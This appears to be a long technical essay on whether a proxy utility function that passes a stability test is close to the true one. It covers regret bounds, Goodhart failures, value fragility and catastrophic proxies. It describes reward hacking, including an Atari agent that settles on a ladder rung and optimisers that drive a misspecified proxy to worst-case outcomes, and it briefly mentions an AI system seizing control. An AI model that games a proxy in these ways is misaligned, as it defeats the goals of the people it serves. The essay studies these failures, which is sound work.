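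Perfect stability is even easier to achieve with a procedure that ignores its inputs. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, measure a decision's robustness by how quickly it shifts as the opinion changes. They have to exclude constant decisions, which never shift, because these trivial procedures would otherwise look best.

### Stability in cluster analysis

Researchers in machine learning have made the same inference from stability to correctness, and have examined it mathematically. A *clustering algorithm* sorts data points into groups, called clusters, and the user often has to choose the number of clusters, k. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews a popular method of choosing k by stability. The user draws several samples of the data, clusters each one using different values of k, and picks the k at which the clusterings differ least. The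 reasoning is that with too many clusters the algorithm must split real groups arbitrarily, and with too few it must merge them arbitrarily, so the result will vary from one sample to the next.

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál tested this reasoning on algorithms that minimise an objective function, such as k-means, which places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. They measured the difference between two clusterings by the probability that a random pair of points is grouped together in one but not the other. An algorithm is stable if the expected difference between the clusterings it produces from two independent samples shrinks to zero as the samples grow.

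Their main theorem is that if the objective has a unique best clustering, any algorithm that approaches the objective's minimum as samples grow is stable. The clusterings from two large samples are both close to the unique best one and therefore close to each other. The proof does not require k to be the right number of clusters. The result resembles the one about margins, since each sample gives the algorithm a slightly different version of the objective, and a single clear optimum keeps the answer nearly the same.

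Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are no real groups, but for every k the best k-means clustering is unique and consists of k equal intervals. So k-means is stable for every k, and stability doesn't help us choose k.

In another example from the same paper, half the data are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. The natural number of clusters is two. With k = 3, the algorithm has to split one of the groups, and it can split either equally well, with centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14. The result is unstable, as the method's supporters would expect. But if slightly more than half of the data lie in the upper group, splitting that group becomes the unique best solution. Three clusters are then stable, although the data still fall into two obvious groups.

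The instability came from the exact symmetry of the data. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál expect most real data sets to lack such symmetry, so stability will usually hold whether or not k, the chosen number of clusters, is sensible. They conclude that stability does not reflect whether k is valid. *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, by Ben-David, Pál and Simon, later gave a complete account for k-means, in which stability depends on the number of optimal solutions.

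Stability is related to the data. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that a clustering is stable if few data points lie near its boundaries, as happens when the groups are well separated. But they give counterexamples to the converse, so stability does not show that the groups are well separated. The 2006 paper acknowledges that the method sometimes works in practice, and leaves open which features of real data make it work.

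## What follows if the true utility is close, and why the test cannot show that it is

Inferring alignment from a pass on the stability test assumes that the true utility V is close to the proxy U. If U and V differ by at most e at every outcome that an available plan can produce, the plan that maximises U has a regret of at most 2e under V, however hard the optimiser searches.

To see why, let p be the best plan under U and q the best under V. No plan's expected score differs by more than e between the two functions, so

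regret(p) = E_q[V] − E_p[V] ≤ (E_q[U] + e) − (E_p[U] − e) ≤ 2e

The last step holds because p scores at least as well as q under U.

No multiple of e smaller than 2e would bound the regret. Suppose plan A scores 10 under the proxy and plan B scores 9.99, but their true utilities are 9 and 10.99. The functions differ by 1 on each plan, so e is 1. The optimiser picks A, and the regret is 1.99. Raising B's proxy score towards 10, and its true utility by the same amount, brings the regret as close to 2 as we like.

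The regret gets this large only because the proxy overrates the chosen plan and underrates the best one. If it overrated every plan by the same amount, the regret would be zero. More generally, if U − V always lies between a and b, the regret is at most b − a.

### Slightly wrong rewards

In his 2018 post *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Eric Langlois proved a version of this result for agents that act over many steps. He asked whether a slightly wrong reward function can lead to an arbitrarily bad policy. He scores a policy by its average reward over the states it visits. If the proxy reward differs from the true reward by less than e for every action in every state, the policy that maximises the proxy has a regret below 2e.

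Langlois divides the regret into three gaps:

- the true score of the best policy minus its proxy score
- the proxy score of the best policy minus the proxy score of the agent's policy
- the proxy score of the agent's policy minus its true score

If none of the gaps exceeds e, the regret is at most 3e. An agent that maximises the proxy perfectly loses nothing from the middle gap, so its regret is at most 2e. That regret can come only from the proxy assigning too little utility to what the best policy does or too much to what the agent's policy does.

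Langlois illustrates this with an agent on a line, where the true reward is 1 at position 1 and 0 everywhere else. One proxy gives a reward of 1 at position 0.999 and 0 everywhere else. Another gives 0.999 at position 1, 0.001 at position 0.999 and −10 at position 2. The largest error is 1 for the first proxy and 10 for the second. Yet the first leads the agent to position 0.999, where it earns no true reward, while the second leads it to position 1. The −10 does no harm because the agent had no reason to visit position 2. Langlois concludes that valuing the wrong things is much worse than putting slightly wrong values on the right things.

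*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a bound for discounted rewards. If the agent uses the true discount factor γ, its loss is at most

2e / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 2 out of a possible 100. If the agent's discount factor differs from the true one, the bound has an extra term, which is 50 when the true factor is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.98. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the bound gives little assurance about an agent with perfect rewards and a slightly wrong discount factor.

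### What a pass adds to the bound

If V is within e of U, the regret is at most 2e whether U passes the perturbation test, fails it or is never tested.

Passing the test can improve on this if V lies in the tested neighbourhood. If the same plan p is best under every function there, p is also best under V and has zero regret. But the tester chooses the size of the neighbourhood, which has no effect on where V is.

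The research department's true utility, V, is far outside the neighbourhood it tested. On a scale where the present routine scores 0 and the steady programme scores 1, the proxy and V differ by 5.75 on the plan with many versions of each paper. The changes that the department tried moved this plan's score by at most 0.6, so the difference between the proxy and V on this plan is almost ten times as large as the test covered.

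The bound still holds for the department, but it limits the loss in true utility only to 2e, which is at least 11.5. The department's best and worst plans differ by only 2.5 in true utility, so the bound rules out none of them.

### Approximation and generalisation

The 2e bound seems to conflict with Goodhart's law, since it implies that strong optimisation of a good approximation is safe. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, addressed this in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post that proposes stopping optimisation early when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be small. He gave the same argument and said that the familiar Goodhart failures are failures of generalisation, not approximation. In each case the proxy tracks the goal under some conditions and is almost unrelated to it under others.

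One of his examples is the story that the British offered a reward for dead snakes, hoping to get rid of snakes, and people responded by farming them. Suppose hunters can bring in up to 100 wild snakes a year, and each one means one fewer at large. As long as people only hunt, the number of dead snakes matches the true benefit exactly, and e is zero. A farm that delivers 1,000 snakes brings no benefit, so on that plan the proxy is wrong by 1,000. The perturbation test would miss this error because small changes to how an official counts snakes, like the department's changes to how it counts papers, don't change the best plan.

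Wentworth also gives the example of Soviet factories that were rewarded for the number of nails they made and turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In both cases the 2e bound is correct but its premise is false. People had compared the proxy and the goal only on plans that someone had already tried.

A contributor to the research behind the post replied that this fits the research's geometry. Two reward functions can look close when people compare them on the behaviour they usually see, such as honest snake hunting, but be far apart when all states and actions count equally. As people optimise, their behaviour changes and the two functions stop agreeing.

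In the comments on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim objected that Langlois's result assumes a correct model of the system and no adversarial pressure, so it covers only the regressional kind of failure. He is right about the model. If the decision maker misjudges each plan's expected proxy score by up to d, perhaps because her probabilities are wrong, the limit on regret rises to 2e + 2d. But the inequality doesn't require the errors to be random. It holds even against an opponent, as long as he cannot bring about an outcome where U and V differ by more than e. This is hard to know, because he will look for the outcomes where they differ most. Abram Demski, another commenter, thought it unrealistic to assume a limit on the error at every outcome. He expected a small average error at best, which gives a maximiser no such guarantee.

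### Regret along a line

A tester might hope to learn something about distant utility functions by watching what happens as she moves away from the proxy. Suppose the true utility is U + th, where h is a fixed function and t is an unknown number. If p is the best plan under U, its regret is

r(t) = max_q E_q[U + th] − E_p[U + th]

For any fixed policy, the expected value of U + th is a straight line in t. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine, where each policy yields expected quantities of several minerals. If the price of one mineral rises steadily, the value of each policy changes at a constant rate. At each t, the value of the best policy is the highest of these lines, so its graph is made of straight pieces and is *convex*, meaning that it never bends downwards. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024)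 proves this for the best value in every state.

The regret is this convex curve minus the straight line for plan p, so it is convex too. It starts at zero, is never negative, and can stay at zero for a long way before it rises.

Suppose plan A is always worth 10 and plan B is worth 9 + t. The proxy is the function at t = 0, so the optimiser picks A.

| t | Value of A | Value of B | Regret of A |
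|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 59 | 49 |

If A is worth 10 and B is worth 9 + t, a test with perturbations up to t = 0.5 finds no regret and no change of plan. The result is the same whether the true utility lies within that range or at t = 50, where choosing A gives 49 less utility than choosing B.

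Convexity does allow some conclusions from a few tested points. If the regret of A is zero at t = 0 and at t = 0.5, it is zero everywhere between them. If a test finds positive regret, the regret at larger values of t is at least proportionally larger, because the curve is convex and starts at zero. For example, a regret of 1 at t = 2 means a regret of at least 25 at t = 50. But a regret of zero at t = 0.5 puts no upper limit on the regret at t = 50.

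Even a tester who went as far as t = 10 could be badly wrong about t = 50. She would see the regret of A rising by 1 for each unit of t and might predict a regret of 49 at t = 50. But if there is also a plan C, worth 2t − 10, the regret there is 80. C is worth −10 at t = 0, far less than the other plans, and at t = 10 it is worth the same as A but much less than B. It overtakes B at t = 19 and is worth 90 at t = 50.

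### How little a neighbourhood covers

A proxy usually contains many adjustable numbers, such as a weight for each attribute, and several may be wrong at once. Suppose each of n weights may be off by up to ½ in either direction. The possible combinations of weights fill a cube centred on the proxy, with sides of length 1. Testing every combined change of length up to ½ covers the largest ball that fits inside the cube.

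| Number of weights | Share of the cube inside the ball | Distance from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 52% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.58 |
| 12 | 0.03% | 1.73 |

With more weights, almost all of the cube's volume is in its corners, where many weights are wrong at once. *Formal methods let you explore the corners* (Cook, 2016) compares this to software, in which each independent option adds a dimension. Paths through a program that are individually rare may together make up nearly all of its use.

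*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) used a geometric argument of this kind against a popular form of sensitivity analysis. The analyst sets every input of a model to its best estimate, then changes one input at a time, putting it back before changing the next. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains that this method never reaches the corners, and that with ten inputs it leaves over 99.75% of the cube unexplored. The method doesn't fill the ball either, because it only tests points on a cross through the centre. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a paper on battery modelling, therefore calls the 0.25% figure "a very generous upper bound". In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example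 of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for linear models, where the effects of separate changes add up. That exception does not cover the perturbation test, because the choice of plan is not linear in the weights, even though the expected utility of a fixed plan is. Suppose plan A has a utility of 10 and plan B has a utility of 5, and raising any one of ten weights to its limit adds 1 to B. If the tester raises the weights one at a time, B never gets above 6, so A is still chosen. But if the true weights are all at their limits, B's utility is 15, and choosing A gives 5 less utility than choosing B.

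If only the weights can be wrong, the tester can work out exactly how much a pass establishes. A plan that is best under two sets of weights is also best under any mixture of them. So if plan p stays best when she moves each weight to its two limits, one at a time, it is best throughout the region spanned by those points. With n weights, that region fills 1/n! of the cube containing all the weights within the limits, which is half of the cube for two weights, a sixth for three, and about one part in 3.6 million for ten.

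She could do much better by testing the corners. Regret is convex in the weights, so it reaches its highest value over the cube at a corner. Ten weights give 1,024 corners, which a computer can often check quickly, and if p is best at all of them, it is best everywhere in the cube. The multi-objective survey describes another method, computing a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighting. Both methods deal thoroughly with errors in the listed weights if the designer has the right list and ranges.

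### Evidence that the proxy is near the truth

A designer may object that the volume of the cube is irrelevant because she didn't choose her weights at random. She knows a good deal about what she wants and has probably corrected the proxy after seeing bad results, so V is more likely to be near the centre than in a corner.

The chance that V lies in the ball depends heavily on how the errors in the weights are distributed. With ten weights, if every point in the cube is equally likely to be the truth, the chance is 0.25%. If instead the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, it is about 99.5%. The test and its result are the same in both cases, so the designer's confidence that V is near must come from what she knows about her errors. Saltelli and colleagues observe that modellers often feel comfortable with their central estimates and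 don't want to move far from them, but that comfort is not a measurement of the errors.

Suppose she has good reason to be 90% confident that V is within e of U. Then, before running any test, she can be 90% confident that her regret is at most 2e. Almost all proxies pass the test, so a pass would barely change her confidence.

Independent evidence has to come from comparing U with V, and the most direct way to do that is to have people judge outcomes. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that judging how helpful or accurate an AI system's response is requires careful human checking, so OpenAI trains a model to predict what people would prefer. Comparing the model's predictions with further human judgements gives evidence of how closely it matches people's preferences, at least on the kinds of response that people have checked.

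Langlois's analysis indicates which outcomes are most worth checking. The designer knows which policy maximises the proxy, so she can ask people to judge what it would do. In the research department, someone could read a few of the 30 papers. The designer doesn't know the truly best policy, but Langlois points out that she can compare the agent with any other policy instead, such as what a competent person does now. If the proxy doesn't underrate that person's behaviour by more than e or overrate the agent's by more than e, the agent will do at most 2e worse than the person.

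Langlois also sketches a procedure that uses this idea. People label the rewards for examples of human behaviour, and the designer fits a proxy that doesn't underrate those examples. The designer then finds the policy that maximises the proxy, lowers the proxy's reward for what that policy does, adds more human examples and repeats. If the process succeeds, the resulting policy does at least as well as the human. Langlois calls the proposal "very flawed" and offers it only to show how someone might use the bounds.

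Another source of evidence is the behaviour of an expert. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the choices of someone who is assumed to act well by the true one. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives a limit on the largest error in the inferred reward after N observed choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

(R / (1 − γ)) · √( ln(|S| · |Π| / δ) / 2N )

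where R is the highest possible reward, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal. Suppose there are 100 states with four actions each, γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any fixed choice of actions could be optimal. To limit the error to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 730,000 observed choices. The 2e bound for discounted rewards then limits the loss to 2 out of a possible 10. The limit shrinks as observations accumulate, because each one carries information about the true reward.

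The paper's experiments also use 80% of the expert's choices to learn the reward and the remaining 20% to count the states where the learned policy acts differently from the expert. Like the perturbation test, this check varies part of the agent's objective, here the discount factor, and looks at the resulting policy. But it compares the versions by how well they match the expert's choices, so it can reject an objective for being bad.

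Closeness at every outcome is enough to limit regret, but it isn't always necessary. If the proxy is the true utility plus an independent error, and extreme values of true utility are more common than extreme errors, then selecting harder on the proxy keeps raising true utility without limit. A participant made this point in the discussion of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a post about training AI systems on human judgements, in reply to the claim that a model of human preferences can be slightly wrong but must be approximately correct everywhere.

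A critic answered that the error is unlikely to be independent. If the proxy and the true utility are unrelated functions and the error is defined as the difference between them, the error will usually be high where the proxy is highest, because it is calculated from the proxy. The defender of the result agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption and probably the argument's biggest weakness, but thought it natural to treat the error as a separate term when the proxy leaves out part of the true utility or rewards ways to trick the people who judge it.

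## Small differences that lead to large losses

Regret stays small when a proxy is close to the true utility at every outcome. But people often call a utility function "slightly wrong" in a weaker sense, for example because its description contains one mistake or because it disagrees with the true utility in only a few cases. Optimizing a function that is wrong in these ways can lose all of the achievable value.

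### The claim that value is fragile

In his essay *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. According to a later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, designers who leave out one thing that people value could end up with a dull, pointless or empty future, even if they get everything else right.

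Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves one component out of an otherwise good description of value. Without boredom, people might repeat a single optimised experience forever. Without contact with reality, they might spend their lives inside machines that give them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, a civilisation might flourish with nobody to experience it. He claimed only that more than one kind of single error leads to a large loss, not that every error does.

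The philosopher Joe Carlsmith repeats Katja Grace's objection that these examples are very specific sorts of "slightly different". Each deletes a whole component and leaves the rest intact. In her 2019 post, Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. She expected a machine that learned values from examples to make milder mistakes, just as a modern system's imperfect picture of a face usually still looks like a face.

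Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim, which Carlsmith also quotes. If someone has an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, Yudkowsky expects the value of the resulting world to fall rapidly.

A small change to the description of a utility function can change the function greatly. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of the whole utility function, which is essentially a one-bit change and produces the worst possible result. But if the function has a single smooth peak and the change moves that peak slightly, the harm is small.

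Suppose the true utility of a dial setting x between −10 and 10 is 10 − x². If the proxy puts the peak at 0.1 instead of 0, the optimiser loses 0.01 of true utility. If the proxy has the wrong sign, the optimiser turns the dial to one end, where the true utility is −90.

As a reviewer of Grace's post pointed out, whether a small difference leads to a large loss depends on which changes are allowed and what happens afterwards. Two people can agree about the flaw in an AI system's goals but disagree about the outcome, because one may imagine a single system that takes control at once and maximises without limit, while the other imagines many systems that people keep correcting.

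Carlsmith looked for a formal argument that value is fragile under extreme optimisation. The closest he found was extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking true utility in unusual states. If the correlation disappears completely there, even the highest possible proxy score is no evidence about true utility. We should then expect the option with that score to have the average true utility of a random option, which is almost nothing for most people if the options are arrangements of matter.

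Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. He also points out that the argument seems to apply to differences between people. Classical utilitarians, who value happiness as well as the absence of suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and negative utilitarians for nothingness.

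Even so, Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do much better with such power than an AI system that cared only about paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable, and it would help to know which ones when judging AI systems. People's values might also converge if they reflected for long enough, although Carlsmith regards this as a strong hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Convergence would shrink the differences, but any that remained could still lead to large losses.

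### One wrong state

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who train an agent whose utility function U may differ from the true utility V. The researchers can guarantee that U resembles V in some stated way, and they deploy any agent that meets this condition. The agent then optimises the world with a power k, which can grow without limit.

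When k is zero, every state of the world keeps its initial probability. As k increases, the expected proxy score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability moves to states where U is close to its highest value. One optimiser that behaves like this is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which gives state x the probability

P_k(x) = p(x) · e^(kU(x)) / Σ p(y) · e^(kU(y))

where p is the initial distribution and the sum runs over all states y.

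Cross and colleagues call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation leaves the expected true utility no higher than η, whatever the initial distribution and whichever optimiser of this kind the agent uses. If η is the lowest value that V takes, the proxy is *catastrophic*. This definition is demanding. If the best and worst states tie for the highest proxy score, some optimisers will settle on the worst state, but the proxy is not catastrophic because others will settle on the best.

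Their first results concern a world with N states, where utilities run from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best. They assume that the proxy U differs from V in at most a fraction β of the states. If V is not constant and no state is perfect, a catastrophic proxy can meet this condition whenever β is at least 1/N. Copying V and changing the score of the worst state to 1 produces such a proxy. If β is below 1/N, U must equal V in every state.

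Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Turning one train slows it down, and turning both makes them crash.

| Switches | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three states out of four. If the four states are equally likely at the start, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

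| Power k | Probability of a crash | Expected proxy | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The condition is much harder to enforce with more switches, because each one doubles the number of settings. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so a guarantee that the proxy is wrong about no more than one setting in a million would still allow a catastrophic proxy.

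People who regard many states as perfect have some protection against a catastrophic proxy. Such a proxy must be wrong about every perfect state, because otherwise one of them would still score 1 and an optimiser could choose it. If m states are perfect and V takes at least three different values, the proxy must be wrong about at least m + 1 states. With 99 perfect states out of 1,000, it must be wrong about at least 100 of them, or 10%. A proxy with fewer errors can still lead some optimisers to a bad state.

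### A thin spike at the worst state

Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, because the finite result might seem to depend on counting even slight disagreements and on jumps in utility from one state to the next. In this world, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and the utility functions U and V are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. They choose a tolerance α and a probability β, and guarantee that U and V differ by more than α with probability less than β when they sample a state at random. They may sample some regions more heavily than others, as long as they spread the probability continuously rather than concentrating it on single points.

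Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every such V and for all α and β between 0 and 1, however small. Their construction has five steps:

1. Find a state b where the true utility is 0.
2. Copy V, but raise any value below λ to λ and lower any value above 1 − λ to 1 − λ, where λ is at most α/2.
3. In a small ball around b, raise the function to a peak of exactly 1 at b.
4. In a ball of the same size around some other state a, lower the function to 0 at a, so that the proxy also covers the full range.
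5. Shrink both balls until the chance of sampling a state in either of them is below β.

Outside the two balls, the proxy is within α of the true utility. The proxy is highest at b, so enough optimisation concentrates the probability around b, and the expected true utility falls towards 0.

Suppose the world has one dimension and the researchers sample it evenly, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. They can set λ to 0.005 and give each spike a radius of 0.0002, so the spikes together cover 0.08% of the line. A random check would nearly always show that the proxy is accurate to within 0.01, but at b the proxy is 1 and the true utility is 0.

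In higher dimensions, the spike can be wider. In ten dimensions, a ball half as wide as the cube fills only about 2.4 millionths of it. If researchers checked a million random states, they would expect about five in total to fall inside two such balls.

Someone who knew the worst state could check the proxy there directly. If that state is unique, no proxy that passes the check can be fully catastrophic. But the proxy's spike could be right beside the worst state, so Cross and colleagues still find proxies that bring the true utility arbitrarily close to 0.

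### Existence and likelihood

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. They call their spiked function not particularly natural. In the one-dimensional example, it rises from almost 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.0002. They expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the condition on the proxy is strict.

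Calculating the chance of a catastrophe requires a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. A function with an extra spike in exactly the wrong place usually takes longer to describe than the same function without it, so such functions might be rare.

A common way to define a function's simplicity is by the length of the shortest program that computes it, but that length depends on the computer that runs the program. One can make any particular function as probable or improbable as one likes by choosing a suitable computer. Cross and colleagues therefore think a useful result would need stronger assumptions about which functions count as simple for a given training process.

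*Formalizing the fragility of values* expresses the belief that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations an AI system might actually end up with would be catastrophic under plausible optimisation, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to good outcomes. The research it proposes includes finding these proportions.

A proxy can also be catastrophic without a strange spike. Cross and colleagues prove a separate result about proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. Other researchers have studied an error people often make when trying to describe what they want.

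### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines proxies that reward a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself. Terminal goals are things people want for their own sake, and instrumental goals are things they want because they lead to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which.

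Their example has three states, and an agent that can choose to move or to stay.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | Common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

People want the highest average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or 0.971 per step. The worst an agent can do is stay at the instrumental goal, losing 1 at every step.

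Now suppose the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 101/102 = 0.990 | 99/102 = 0.971 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises this proxy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. The terminal goal still has a proxy reward of 100, but reaching it again requires another long wait in the common state.

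Marklund and colleagues describe such proxies as mixtures of reward and *long-run value*, which measures how much a state adds to total reward over time, compared with the best long-run average. Apart from a positive factor and a constant, the proxy is

(1 − w) · reward + w · long-run value

where w is the degree of mixing. In this example the instrumental goal has a long-run value 97.1 higher than the common state, because the agent has finished waiting and is one step from earning 100. The terminal goal's long-run value is 99.0 higher than the common state's. Setting w to about 2% produces the proxy in the table.

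For any fixed degree of mixing w, however small, the agent provably gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof covers ε below w/3 and M above 9/w², so for a 10% mixture it covers every case with ε below 0.033 and M above 900.

In other environments, a similar error does no harm. Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in their diagrams. With these values, if a proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1, staying earns 1 per step and always moving earns 21/17, or about 1.24, so the agent keeps moving, as people want.

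Standard methods of learning rewards from human choices can cause this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip is leading, and analyse comparisons between two single steps from the same state. If these comparisons link all the states and there is enough data, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant, so w is 100%. With ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

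Marklund and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train agents on Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward favoured the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

The danger is greatest when high-reward states are hard to revisit but an agent can easily stay in low-reward states that lead to something good. Marklund and colleagues expect these conditions to be common, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. They also say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

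### The geometry of the mistake

A small change to the reward has such a large effect because of the policies available. In the long run, each policy spends a share of its time in each of the three states. These shares add up to 1, so we can draw each policy as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents spending all the time in one of the states.

With ε = 0.01, no policy can spend more than 1/102 of its time, or just under 1%, at the terminal goal. The achievable policies therefore form a very thin triangle along the edge between the common state and the instrumental goal. Its corners are staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal, and always moving, which lies slightly above the edge.

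The reward function is an arrow in this diagram, and the best policy is the corner that lies furthest in the arrow's direction. Because the terminal goal's reward is so large, the arrow for the true reward points almost straight up. The triangle is flat, so the side joining the constant-movement policy to the instrumental-goal policy is almost horizontal. The line that separates rewards favouring one of these policies from rewards favouring the other is perpendicular to that side, so it also points almost straight up, and a slight turn takes the arrow across it.

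In the numerical example, changing −1 to 1 turns the arrow by just under one degree. Measured by this angle, the two reward functions are nearly identical, but one leads to the best policy and the other to the worst.

### Agreement with the error bound

Both results are consistent with the rule that regret is at most 2e, where e is the largest error. In each example, however, e is too large for this bound to be useful.

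| Example | Why the error looks small | Largest error e | 2e | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two railway switches | One state in four is wrong | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Spike on a line | Errors above 0.01 affect 0.08% of states | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Means treated as ends | The error is 2% of the range of rewards | 2 | 4 | 1.97 |

In the railway and spike examples, the researchers' condition limits how often the proxy is wrong, but not how large the error can be when it is. An optimiser picks the state with the highest proxy score rather than a random one, and in both examples that state has the largest error. If researchers could guarantee that U and V differ by at most 0.01 at every state, the regret would be at most 0.02 and the spike would be impossible.

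In the three-state example, the proxy is wrong by 2 at the instrumental goal. This error is small compared with the reward of 100, but slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst policies, which is only 1.97 per step. The difference is that small because the agent can collect the 100 only about once in 102 steps.

The error also grows when the agent changes its behaviour. An agent that always moves visits the instrumental goal once in 102 steps, so the proxy overstates its average reward by only 0.02. Checked against this agent's record, the proxy would appear accurate to within about 2%. But once the agent stays at the instrumental goal, the proxy overstates its reward by 2 at every step.

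### What a pass means to each side

A perturbation test can sometimes detect these proxies. In the one-dimensional example, the spike at the worst state scores 1, while the truly best states score 0.995. If the tester adds 0.01 to the proxy scores of those states, the optimiser moves from the spike to one of them. The tester learns that two very different outcomes have nearly equal scores. She still needs someone to judge which is better, because even a perfectly accurate utility function can have near-ties.

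She would have no such warning if the proxy in the three-state example gave the instrumental goal a reward of 3, which corresponds to mixing in about 4% of long-run value. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 3 per step and always moving earns 1.01, so the agent stays as long as no reward changes by more than 1. An agent that maximises the true reward keeps moving as long as no reward changes by more than 0.99. The proxy that leads to the worst policy is therefore about as stable as the true reward.

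If value is fragile, passing the stability test does not rule out a catastrophic error in the proxy. It does not follow that the proxy probably contains one, because accurate proxies also pass and the theorems give no probabilities.

Someone who shares Grace's view can still expect the errors in learned values to be mostly harmless. Passing the stability test is little evidence for that view, which depends on what errors training produces and how much harm they do when a strong optimiser acts on them.

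## Attributes the proxy leaves out

A designer is much more likely to forget something that matters, or leave it out because it is hard to measure, than to put a spike at the worst state of the world by accident. The research department made this kind of omission when it counted papers and ignored whether they were worth reading. Even testing every combination of its weights would not have revealed the mistake, because the missing attribute had no weight to change.

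### A budget with one item missing

The numbers in this example are invented. A town council has 12 units of money to divide among roads, parks and flood defences, and spends a, b and c on them. Its proxy covers only roads and parks:

U = √a + √b

The square roots mean that each further unit spent on the same item adds less than the one before. The true utility also includes flood defences, with a weight w that nobody on the council has worked out:

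V = √a + √b + w√c

The proxy is highest when the council spends 6 on roads, 6 on parks and nothing on flood defences. This plan, (6, 6, 0), scores 2√6, or about 4.90, and its regret depends on w.

| w | Truly best plan | Best true utility | True utility of (6, 6, 0) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 | 0 |
| 1 | (4, 4, 4) | 6.00 | 4.90 | 1.10 |
| 10 | (0.12, 0.12, 11.76) | 34.99 | 4.90 | 30.09 |

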